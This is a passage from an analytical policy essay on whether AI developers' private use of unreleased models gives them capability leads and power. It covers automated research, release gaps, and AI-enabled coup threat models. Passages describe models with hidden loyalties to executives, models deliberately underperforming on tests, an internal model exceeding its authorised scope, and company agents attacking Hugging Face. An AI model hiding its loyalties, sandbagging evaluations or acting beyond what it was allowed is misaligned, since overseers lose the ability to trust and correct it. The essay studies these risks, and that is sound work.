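Estimates of the effect on productivity vary widely. Anthropic reported that its staff experienced an average fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model (cited in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 gave a range of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Both estimates rely on people's impressions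 of their own work. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though that surely doesn't mean they did eight times as much research.

Evidence on the quality of automated research is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. They also report that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. Outside the companies, Trehan and Chopra studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

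*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) records OpenAI's goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It used "intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This is a much weaker claim than saying that AI can run a research programme.

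In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This ratio measures how much machine work the researchers use, so it doesn't imply that they get four times as much done. OpenAI cautions that its figures on coding and experiments can be hard to interpret. It expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, and it thinks computing may matter more as other constraints ease. A company would see roughly this pattern if the elasticity of substitution were low.

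Safety concerns might also slow the loop. OpenAI has admitted that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026). If OpenAI slowed down for this reason and a competitor didn't, the competitor could gain a lead without better technology.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues used the 2026 figures to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for example. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

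1. the return to research, which plays the same role as *r* and which they set at 1;
2. the proportional increase in research effort from one extra index point, which is the number they most need and know least about;
3. the number of index points that a company gains when its software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), which they put at 6.5.

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. With these values, each extra index point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

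One estimate of how close Anthropic is to the threshold compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from around that time didn't show a clear productivity gain from AI, so the estimate starts from zero. If the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain is right, productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have required an almost twelvefold gain over those 16 points. METR's survey range would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

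Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger. Their reading is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the return to research being 1. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent. The fourfold figure would then be enough, but METR's figures still wouldn't be. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent jump, since the latest models have probably helped researchers more than earlier ones.

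Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's speed-up in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. He gave this view in an essay on 22 November 2026 that also proposes common limits on how capable models may become. He is well placed to know, and he has no obvious reason to play automation down, since OpenAI advertises its automated intern. But this is his judgement rather than a measurement, and the two causes overlap. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so some of the investment in computing was paying for automation.

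If Pachocki is right, money can buy the kind of speed-up seen so far, so well-funded competitors could match it. That may not last, because he thinks that as early as 2027 AI could help find improvements in pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data. In a METR study of August 2025, which predates all the evidence from 2026, experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration in effective computing by 2029 at 20 per cent, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 8 per cent.

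An acceleration could also be narrow or brief. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably speed up most on tasks with easily checked results, such as software and mathematics. Some of these tasks leave little room for improvement. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already reach half the maximum possible efficiency, research can at most double it. A company might then get much better at optimising its training code while its model gets only slightly better at business strategy or persuasion.

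### Which findings would favour which position

Evidence that *r* is well above 1 and that labour can easily replace computing would most strengthen the claim that structural separation leaves private use untouched. A company without a chip or cloud business could then build a growing lead almost entirely from software. Its competitors would also have to lack comparable research tools, because the company gains no extra advantage if they speed up equally.

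Evidence that computing is hard to replace would strengthen the case for separation, because the companies with the most chips would have the fastest automated research. Taking those chips away from a model developer would directly slow its research. Separation would do less to restrain an independent developer that can afford to rent all the computing it wants.

An *r* clearly below 1 would support the view that private use gives no decisive advantage, as would similar speed-ups at several companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both report rapid automation, which gives that view some support. But one publishes a share of work and the other a ratio of workdays, so it is impossible to tell which is speeding up more, and the size of a future lead depends on that difference.

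The companies could easily supply some of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling researchers alone would help little, and doubling computing alone would help nearly as much as doubling both, computing is the bottleneck. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how much of their internal AI computing runs models used for research and other privileged work. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes to running AI models, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of a company's research effort is automated.

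## How far unreleased models run ahead, and for how long

Every developer has some private lead because its staff use each model before outsiders can, and automated research might widen that lead. There is little direct evidence of how large it is, and people often cite figures about other gaps instead.

| Gap | How to measure it | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's best internal model and its own best released model | Give both models the same tests, or count the days between first internal use and release | The developer and any testers it invites |
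| The leading developer and its rivals | Compare the scores of their models on the same tests | Anyone, but only for released models |
| Closed and open-weight models | Count the months until an open-weight model matches a closed one | Anyone, but only for released models |

The gap in the first row is between a developer's internal model and its own released model. The private lead is the gap between the internal model and the best model outsiders can use, so it can be smaller. Suppose the internal model at Ashdown, the hypothetical independent developer, scores 110 on some index, its released model scores 100, and a rival sells a model that scores 106. Ashdown is ten points ahead of its own product but has a private lead of only four points. If the rival's model scored 112, Ashdown would have no private lead.

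### Dates of internal use and release

Developers seldom publish the date their staff start using a model, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives it. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to review its behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, which the company had never done before. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and offered it to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

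OpenAI has been less exact about GPT-6 Astra. Its page for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, puts the internal roll-out "weeks before launch". OpenAI had an internal version by 1 August, when it announced mathematical results from one, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). The model launched on 3 September, at first for a limited set of organisations, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. The table also includes GPT-4, the older case that Stix and colleagues describe.

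| Model | Inside the company | First customers or partners | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before release | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 1.4 months (42 days) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 at the latest | 3 September 2026 | At least 1.1 months (33 days) |

The dates don't count access by people who only tested the models. Anthropic, for example, had several outside groups, including government bodies, evaluate Mythos Preview.

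*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes developers using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, which is in line with the two recent delays. But the table probably makes private leads look shorter than they are, because it can only include models that were eventually released. If a company keeps a model private for two years and then replaces it, that model has no release date and isn't counted in the average.

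Giving a few partners access is also far from releasing a model to the public. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. The public got Claude Fable 5 in June, about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic (2026), Fable 5 is one of two configurations of a newer model, and the company reserved the other, Mythos 5, for trusted partners. The article *Behold Mythos!* says the two differ only in what they will answer. Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts on topics such as security, biology or chemistry. The public may therefore have waited three and a half months for help with a novel, but it was still waiting for help finding software flaws.

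However, the model staff started using in February was an early version, so the final version was private for less than six weeks.

A delay in days means little until we know how much models improve in that time. One yardstick is METR's time horizon, which doubles about every 131 days. At that pace, a company that is six weeks ahead has a model with a time horizon about 25 per cent longer, and a company six months ahead has one about 2.6 times as long. These are averages, and progress is lumpy. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most of its releases, so those particular six weeks were probably worth more than 25 per cent. (It attributed the jump to factors other than automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.)

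### Models that stayed inside

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). So by late September, within a month of Astra's launch, OpenAI had a newer model than the one on sale. We can't tell from this how much better the newer model was.

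Mathematics provides better evidence, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results from models that nobody else could use. In an early case in 2025, OpenAI presented a model that could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Digital Watch's *GPT-5 to launch soon as OpenAI showcases major AI milestone* reports that the model belonged to an internal research track, and that GPT-5, the company's next release, would not have the same mathematical ability.

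The 2026 results are much more impressive. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. It published a proof of each in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In September it claimed a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to The Next Web, OpenAI followed in October with 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model.

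Outsiders have checked these later claims less thoroughly. Mathematicians think the Navier–Stokes proof looks correct but have not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Many of the 722 manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* says that confirming them could take some time.

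The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which are closely related to how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2 per cent of these zeros are where Riemann expected them, up from the previous record of 41.6 per cent. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the argument, two outside experts examined it at short notice, and Claude also wrote a version that a computer can verify. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself.

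On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the whole Riemann Hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. The people who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement that experts had already vetted for Mathlib. Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

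That is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but on 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute won't consider a prize until a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Mathematicians also have to understand the proof before they accept it. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University accepts the result but says he doesn't yet understand it, and Alpöge hasn't mastered all of the mathematics himself.

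The proof is only limited evidence about the private lead. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Alpöge's announcement didn't identify the version of Claude he used. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that it was an unreleased "research" version. That version may or may not be the one from August, and Anthropic has released several models since then, so outsiders can't work out how long it has been private.

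The model's contribution is also hard to separate from Alpöge's. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One step of that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps. To measure the private lead, someone would have to give Alpöge the best released model and the same amount of computing, and see how far they got.

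Companies also choose which results to publish. OpenAI says it spent less than $2,000, at an earlier model's token prices, on each of Astra's ten problems. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, remarks that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it spent that much on without success. A large lead in mathematics also may not come with an equal lead in business strategy or lobbying.

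Still, these results suggest that private leads are not trivial. At least in mathematics, both companies appear to have had unreleased models that could do things nobody had publicly done with a released one.

### What employees told Axios

Mills's article, which the news site Axios published on 24 November, also contains the most direct testimony about the gap. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell. They also said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some would stop training new models altogether.

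Mills doesn't name the sources or report any measurements. The sources are unlikely to have made the gap up, since there are many of them and they work at two competing companies. But "far more powerful" could describe an ordinary new generation of models or a much larger advance, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist about safety.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic put a number on the gap between its unreleased and released models when responding. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of its models.

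Mills also describes a compromise some people favour, in which companies would keep their best models internal and outsiders would get products built on them for particular kinds of work, such as science or mathematics. This would weaken the argument that developers have to release their best models because they need the revenue. A company could sell a research service without letting customers use the underlying model for anything else, while its own staff used it for whatever they liked.

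### Why the open-model lag can't show the private lead

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. The estimate compares only released models, so it leaves out the time a developer's staff have a model before release. That may be why the lead seems smaller than employees suggested to Axios. If Mythos Preview's six weeks are typical, an open model arrives about five and a half months after a closed developer's staff first had something as good.

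The estimate can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose a developer starts using a new model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 July. The table shows what happens if the developer delays the release by two months.

| Case | Closed release | Open model matches it | Lag that outsiders measure | Lag behind the developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
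| Two months of internal use | 1 March | 1 July | 4 months | 6 months |
| Four months, and open developers work independently | 1 May | 1 July | 2 months | 6 months |
| Four months, and open developers learn from the released model | 1 May | 1 September | 4 months | 8 months |

In the second case, open models seem to be catching up only because the closed developer has become more secretive. In the third, the insiders' advantage has grown by two months, but the public estimate hasn't changed. Reality is probably somewhere between these cases, because open developers do some of their own research and also learn from closed models' answers.

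Comparisons of the leading developers' released models have the same weakness. If Anthropic and OpenAI sell equally good models, one of them could still have a much better model in-house. A developer that appears to be behind could even be ahead if it takes longer to release its models.

### Why a gap lasts

Developers usually give safety as the reason for holding a model back. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It concluded that general access would help attackers as well as defenders. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for a similar reason. This kind of gap should close once the safeguards are good enough. That could take a long time, since some of Mills's sources doubt that anyone will find a way to control the most advanced models.

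A model can also stay private because it is expensive to serve. A company may have enough processors to run it for its own staff but not for millions of customers. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens when it used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, which is a small sum for Anthropic but more than most customers could easily spend. Expense alone is unlikely to keep a model private for long, because the developer can charge more, limit how much each customer uses, and widen access as new chips arrive.

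Competition gives developers another motive to hold a model back, since rivals can't distil a model they can't access, and releasing it would show them what is possible. A developer that held a model back for this reason would have little cause to announce it, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

Governments have recently started asking developers to limit access too. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seemed to worry that the wrong people would get access to its hacking abilities. They also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government. The White House had no specific legal authority to block the expansion, and Anthropic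 could in theory have ignored the request.

In June the government went further. Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) sets out the events in a letter from five senators. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours. On 26 June, some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back, and OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. The department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models completely on 30 June.

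Requests like these can widen the private lead even if the developer would rather sell. The White House's request about Mythos concerned new customers and did not require Anthropic's researchers to stop using the model. The June order was unusual because it also covered employees, though only foreign ones. Government requests also change who has exclusive access. If officials can use a model that the public can't, the company is no longer the only one with access, but legislators, journalists and most other companies are no better off.

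An executive order now sets up a government review of frontier models before release, but the review is voluntary. When OpenAI decided to delay Astra in August, it voluntarily informed the administration, a White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### Telling safety from advantage

Outsiders can't tell whether a company is holding a model back for safety or to get ahead, because in both cases the staff use it and customers can't buy it. The company may also have both motives. Fable 5's restrictions stop it from answering prompts about biology, which protects the public, and prompts about distillation, which mainly protects Anthropic from competitors.

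Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is similarly ambiguous. It published a detailed account of the model's dangers and gave the model to partners who could use it to fix software, as one would expect from a company worried about safety. It withheld the model from everyone else, though its own safety policy didn't require it to. But the partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, which left Anthropic as the only company free to use it for AI research. A company looking for an advantage would have wanted much the same terms, so the terms can't rule out that motive, though they aren't evidence that Anthropic had it.

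How a company treats its own staff is better evidence of why it withholds a model. A company that thinks a model is dangerous has reason to restrict its own researchers, but wanting a private lead gives it no such reason. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI reports that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It is hard to see why a company would do this to get ahead, although outsiders have only OpenAI's own account of how much research it lost.

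Even this test is conclusive only while the restrictions last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that internal use was restricted at first, and that Astra then became more widely available to staff as a coding agent. If staff were using it freely while customers waited, OpenAI had a private lead, even if its reasons for the delay were sincere.

The developer's motives matter most for predicting how long a gap will last. If safety is the real reason for holding a model back, the developer should release it when its safeguards are ready. If the developer keeps finding new reasons to wait, outsiders should become more suspicious. But only the developer knows whether the safeguards are ready, unless a law requires it to show the evidence to someone else.

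## Whether a capability lead becomes power outside the firm

A company can have a far better model than anyone else and still have no power over outsiders. If Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, that wouldn't make anyone obey it. To gain power over outsiders, a company has to change what they do, whether by persuading them, paying them, hacking their computers or threatening them.

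In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a few people might use a better model to take control of a country. The coup methods in Stix and colleagues' scenario draw on this Forethought work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that outperforms top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They stated in April 2025 that this was far beyond anything that existed, and they make no claim about how many executives would want to seize power.

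### From exclusive access to a coup

Davidson and colleagues also discuss heads of state and generals. For a company's leaders, their argument comes down to roughly five links.

| Link | How it could happen | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| One company gets far ahead | Automated research turns a lead of months into one of years | Rivals speed up too, or research gets harder |
| Outsiders can't get comparable AI | The company keeps its most dangerous capabilities private | A rival sells something as good, or someone steals the model |
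| A few insiders control the model | Executives demand unrestricted access, and AI replaces the researchers | Staff refuse, or tell outsiders |
| The insiders gain control of armed force or government | They compromise military AI, build weapons or manipulate politics | Military security works, or officials refuse to cooperate |
| Nobody reverses it | Other forces stand aside, and AI replaces people who resist | Soldiers, courts, the public or other countries fight back |

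A company that is far ahead could have a very large AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, and because AI doesn't sleep, they would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers. The company's AI workforce could be anywhere from a quarter of that number to 2,500 times that number, and we can't infer much from so wide a range about what the company could do. It would also need some of the same chips to serve its customers.

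The leaders of such a company could gain control of armed force in three main ways. First, they could supply AI that has a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve its owner but serves someone else. An executive could order the company's internal models to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached the AI that runs military equipment. Second, the leaders could hack autonomous weapons that the army already uses. Third, they could build factories and robots for ordinary business and then switch them to making drones.

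The secret loyalty and the hacking would work only if the army had already deployed autonomous weapons widely. The private factories would need robots that can do nearly everything human workers do, which Davidson and colleagues accept will take a lot of technical progress.

A coup can succeed with very little force if everyone else stands aside. About 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explains this using an idea from Naunihal Singh's book on military coups. Soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince each unit that the others already support them. AI could help them do this. In one of the Forethought scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces use, and use it to tell everyone that the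 coup has already succeeded.

### Who inside the company has access

Davidson and colleagues treat concentration within a company and concentration in a few companies as separate dangers. In 2025 many employees could use helpful-only models. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to restrict access as models become more dangerous, but think a chief executive could demand an exemption, perhaps by claiming that monitoring would slow the work. If AI also replaced the researchers who need the model for their jobs, only senior leaders might still have access.

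Whoever controls the company's computing power has a further advantage, because a model often does better when it uses more computing power to answer a question. OpenAI's o1 went from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent on a mathematics test as it used more. An executive who gives their own project the most processors can therefore get better answers than a colleague who uses the same model.

Leaders could also hide how good the model is. A model secretly loyal to them could deliberately do badly on tests, so that neither their own staff nor the government would know what it could do.

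The evidence from 2026 doesn't show access narrowing in this way. OpenAI widened its staff's access to Astra over time, and so many people talked to Mills that knowledge of unreleased models probably isn't confined to a few executives. But employees can only act as a check while the company employs them. If AI took over the remaining research, the company could dismiss the people most likely to object. Shareholders couldn't easily replace them as a check at Anthropic, where the founders control a majority of the votes.

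Structural separation wouldn't change any of this, because a company that owns only models can limit its staff's access to them as tightly as a company that also owns chips and a cloud business.

### What a company would have to overcome

Governments have soldiers, police and the legal authority to shut a company down. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 within hours. Davidson and colleagues worry that opposition would usually be slower, because antitrust cases take years and an executive could hide a company's economic power in subsidiaries or in companies owned by allies.

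They are right that antitrust law is slow, as the Google cases illustrate. But the June order shows that officials can act much faster when they think national security is at stake. Knowing when to act is harder. That order concerned models the government already knew about, and officials would struggle to write one for a model they had never heard of.

Coup leaders also need other people's help. Davidson told AXRP that he didn't know of any weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to seize power. He said this was because soldiers have to operate the weapons and governments buy from several manufacturers. He also mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many people were unhappy with how it ran the country.

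Davidson thinks AI could remove these obstacles by operating the weapons and doing the jobs of people who refuse to cooperate. This would take AI that can do most of a country's work, including physical work. Until then, a company that seized the capital would still depend on electricians, lorry drivers and the people who repair its data centres.

Rivals also make it harder for a capability lead to become power outside the firm. If there are two comparable developers, a government can use one company's AI to check the other's. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer frontier developers because of rising costs and possible government centralisation, but acknowledge that the number had been growing. In a dataset of the models with the highest training costs, four groups produced those up to 2020, and more than twenty have produced the later ones.

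A secret loyalty would have to survive this checking for years. As Davidson told AXRP, someone could invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the plan. He also doesn't expect a company's general-purpose model to control weapons directly. An army would have hundreds of specialised AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and the plotters would need a way to control enough of them. Armies already check for foreign sabotage, and those checks might well reveal sabotage by a supplier too.

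Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that the plotters would also have reason to distrust their own AI, because a model that can hide its loyalty from the army might be hiding other goals from the executive. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company could train a model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for itself. But he agreed that a company worried about its model's hidden goals would be less willing to rush it into the armed forces.

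Defenders can use AI too, and they don't always need a model as good as the attacker's. A bank with last year's model can find and fix many flaws before anyone exploits them. But defenders have to know what to look for, and exclusive access helps the attacker most when they don't.

### Strategy

A coup is an extreme case. A company could gain power more gradually, for example by making better decisions than its competitors and regulators.

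In the interview, Davidson expected AI to get good at strategic planning later than at persuasion or coding. A model can learn to persuade from many written conversations that show what worked, and to code by running programs and seeing whether they pass tests. But a political plan is carried out only once, over months, among people who respond to each other, so nobody can find out what a different plan would have achieved. He thought developers might eventually train models on history, simulations and real attempts to get things done.

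Forecasting should be easier to train than planning, because a question such as whether a bill will pass by June eventually has a clear answer. But a good forecast doesn't include a way to change the outcome. Suppose Ashdown, the hypothetical independent developer, has a model that estimates a 70 per cent chance that a hostile bill will pass, when everyone else estimates 50. Ashdown would know to take the bill seriously, but it would still have to find a way to change legislators' votes.

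Anthropic found that Mythos Preview often makes better research decisions than people. This is only weak evidence about its skill at strategy, which, unlike experimental research, involves opponents such as competitors or hostile legislators who try to outwit the strategist.

Even a small advantage in judgement adds up when a company can use it repeatedly. Suppose Ashdown's model raises its chance of winning each of 100 separate contests, such as bids for customers, from 50 to 55 per cent. Its chance of winning more than half of them rises from 46 to 82 per cent. If Ashdown makes one big gamble instead, its chance of success rises by only five points. Better judgement is therefore more useful for running a business than for staging a coup, unless the model is good enough to make the gamble fairly safe.

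Davidson told AXRP that it was much less clear whether a head of state could stage a coup with AI advice alone. The obvious use of the advice would be to get loyal AI systems into the army and government. A company would have to do this without a president's authority, so it would need someone in government to buy its systems. Procurement officials could then refuse, or buy from more than one company.

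Satya Nadella regularly talks decisions through with a model at Microsoft. This is ordinary management, and we can't tell from it whether the decisions got better.

### Influence

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

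The AI beat every group of human persuaders, even though they had good reasons to try hard. The top performers in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics and were paid to research them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement they caused (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
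| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. The last two rows aren't quite comparable, because the last row uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment. On that basis, the AI's advantage before coaching was 6.0 points. The debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

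The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how fast it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. How persuasive each kind of persuader was closely tracked the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation, which was about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the slowed one. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

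The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. People received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

But most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

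A company that wanted to change public opinion would also have to reach people. If it got 5 per cent of a country's adults to have one of these conversations, and the effects were the same as in the experiments, average agreement across the country would be about 0.6 points higher at first and 0.1 points higher after several months. In a country with 50 million adults, this would take 2.5 million people willing to spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a stranger, which participants in the experiments were paid to do.

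The results are even harder to apply to legislators, who know who is lobbying them and often have long relationships with the lobbyists. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and only in text. Legislators are few enough, though, that Ashdown could write to each one every week. No participant talked repeatedly with the same persuader about the same issue over months, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would build up.

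The experiments are also weak evidence for the power of private models. The AI persuaders were six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that outsiders could use. If the AI advantage comes mostly from writing speed, a better private model might add little, because the models on sale already write faster than anyone can read. A rival campaign could also buy access to one of those models and use it to respond.

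Owning a way to reach people may matter more than having the best model. A developer that also runs a social network or a search engine can put its arguments in front of millions of people who never asked for them. Jayapal's framework would keep chartered AI companies out of both businesses, so here a separation rule could restrain a developer's influence even if its model stayed private. Social networks that verify their users' identities could also make it harder for a company to pose as thousands of citizens.

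Hackenburg and colleagues raise a different danger, posed by models that are on sale. If both sides of a political contest use equally good AI, the companies that supply it could still influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A neutrality rule might not prevent this. If Ashdown's model refused to argue for a tax on computing no matter who asked, Ashdown would be treating all its customers equally.

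Academics and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran these experiments and wrote the AI's instructions. So the results show what models can do, but aren't evidence that a developer has used one on voters or legislators for its own benefit. Davidson claimed in passing in the interview that Elon Musk was altering the prompts of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to promote political views Musk likes. Davidson gave no evidence for this, and the claim concerns a released product.

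Developers and their executives also spend money openly on lobbying and elections. American lobbying reports show how much a company spent and on which issues, but not whether it used a private model in that work, for example to write its letters. If it did, and the model made that spending more effective, the spending figures would understate the company's influence.

### Hacking

A developer can most easily turn a private lead into an advantage over outsiders through hacking. A software flaw is most useful to an attacker while the defender doesn't know about it, and a better model can find flaws that released models miss. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit flaws by itself, which broadly agrees with Anthropic's own findings.

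Success in a test doesn't show that a model could take over a government. A real target may have backups, systems that aren't connected to the internet, and staff watching its network. Even a successful attacker may only steal information or cause temporary disruption. Hacking a ministry's email doesn't give anyone the minister's authority, although it might reveal something that Ashdown could use to blackmail the minister.

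An attacker's advantage also disappears once software companies fix the flaws. Anthropic gave up some of the advantage it would have had in any attack of its own when it shared Mythos Preview with organisations that maintain important software. Other developers might not share their models this way, and the partners Anthropic chose are better protected than the organisations it left out.

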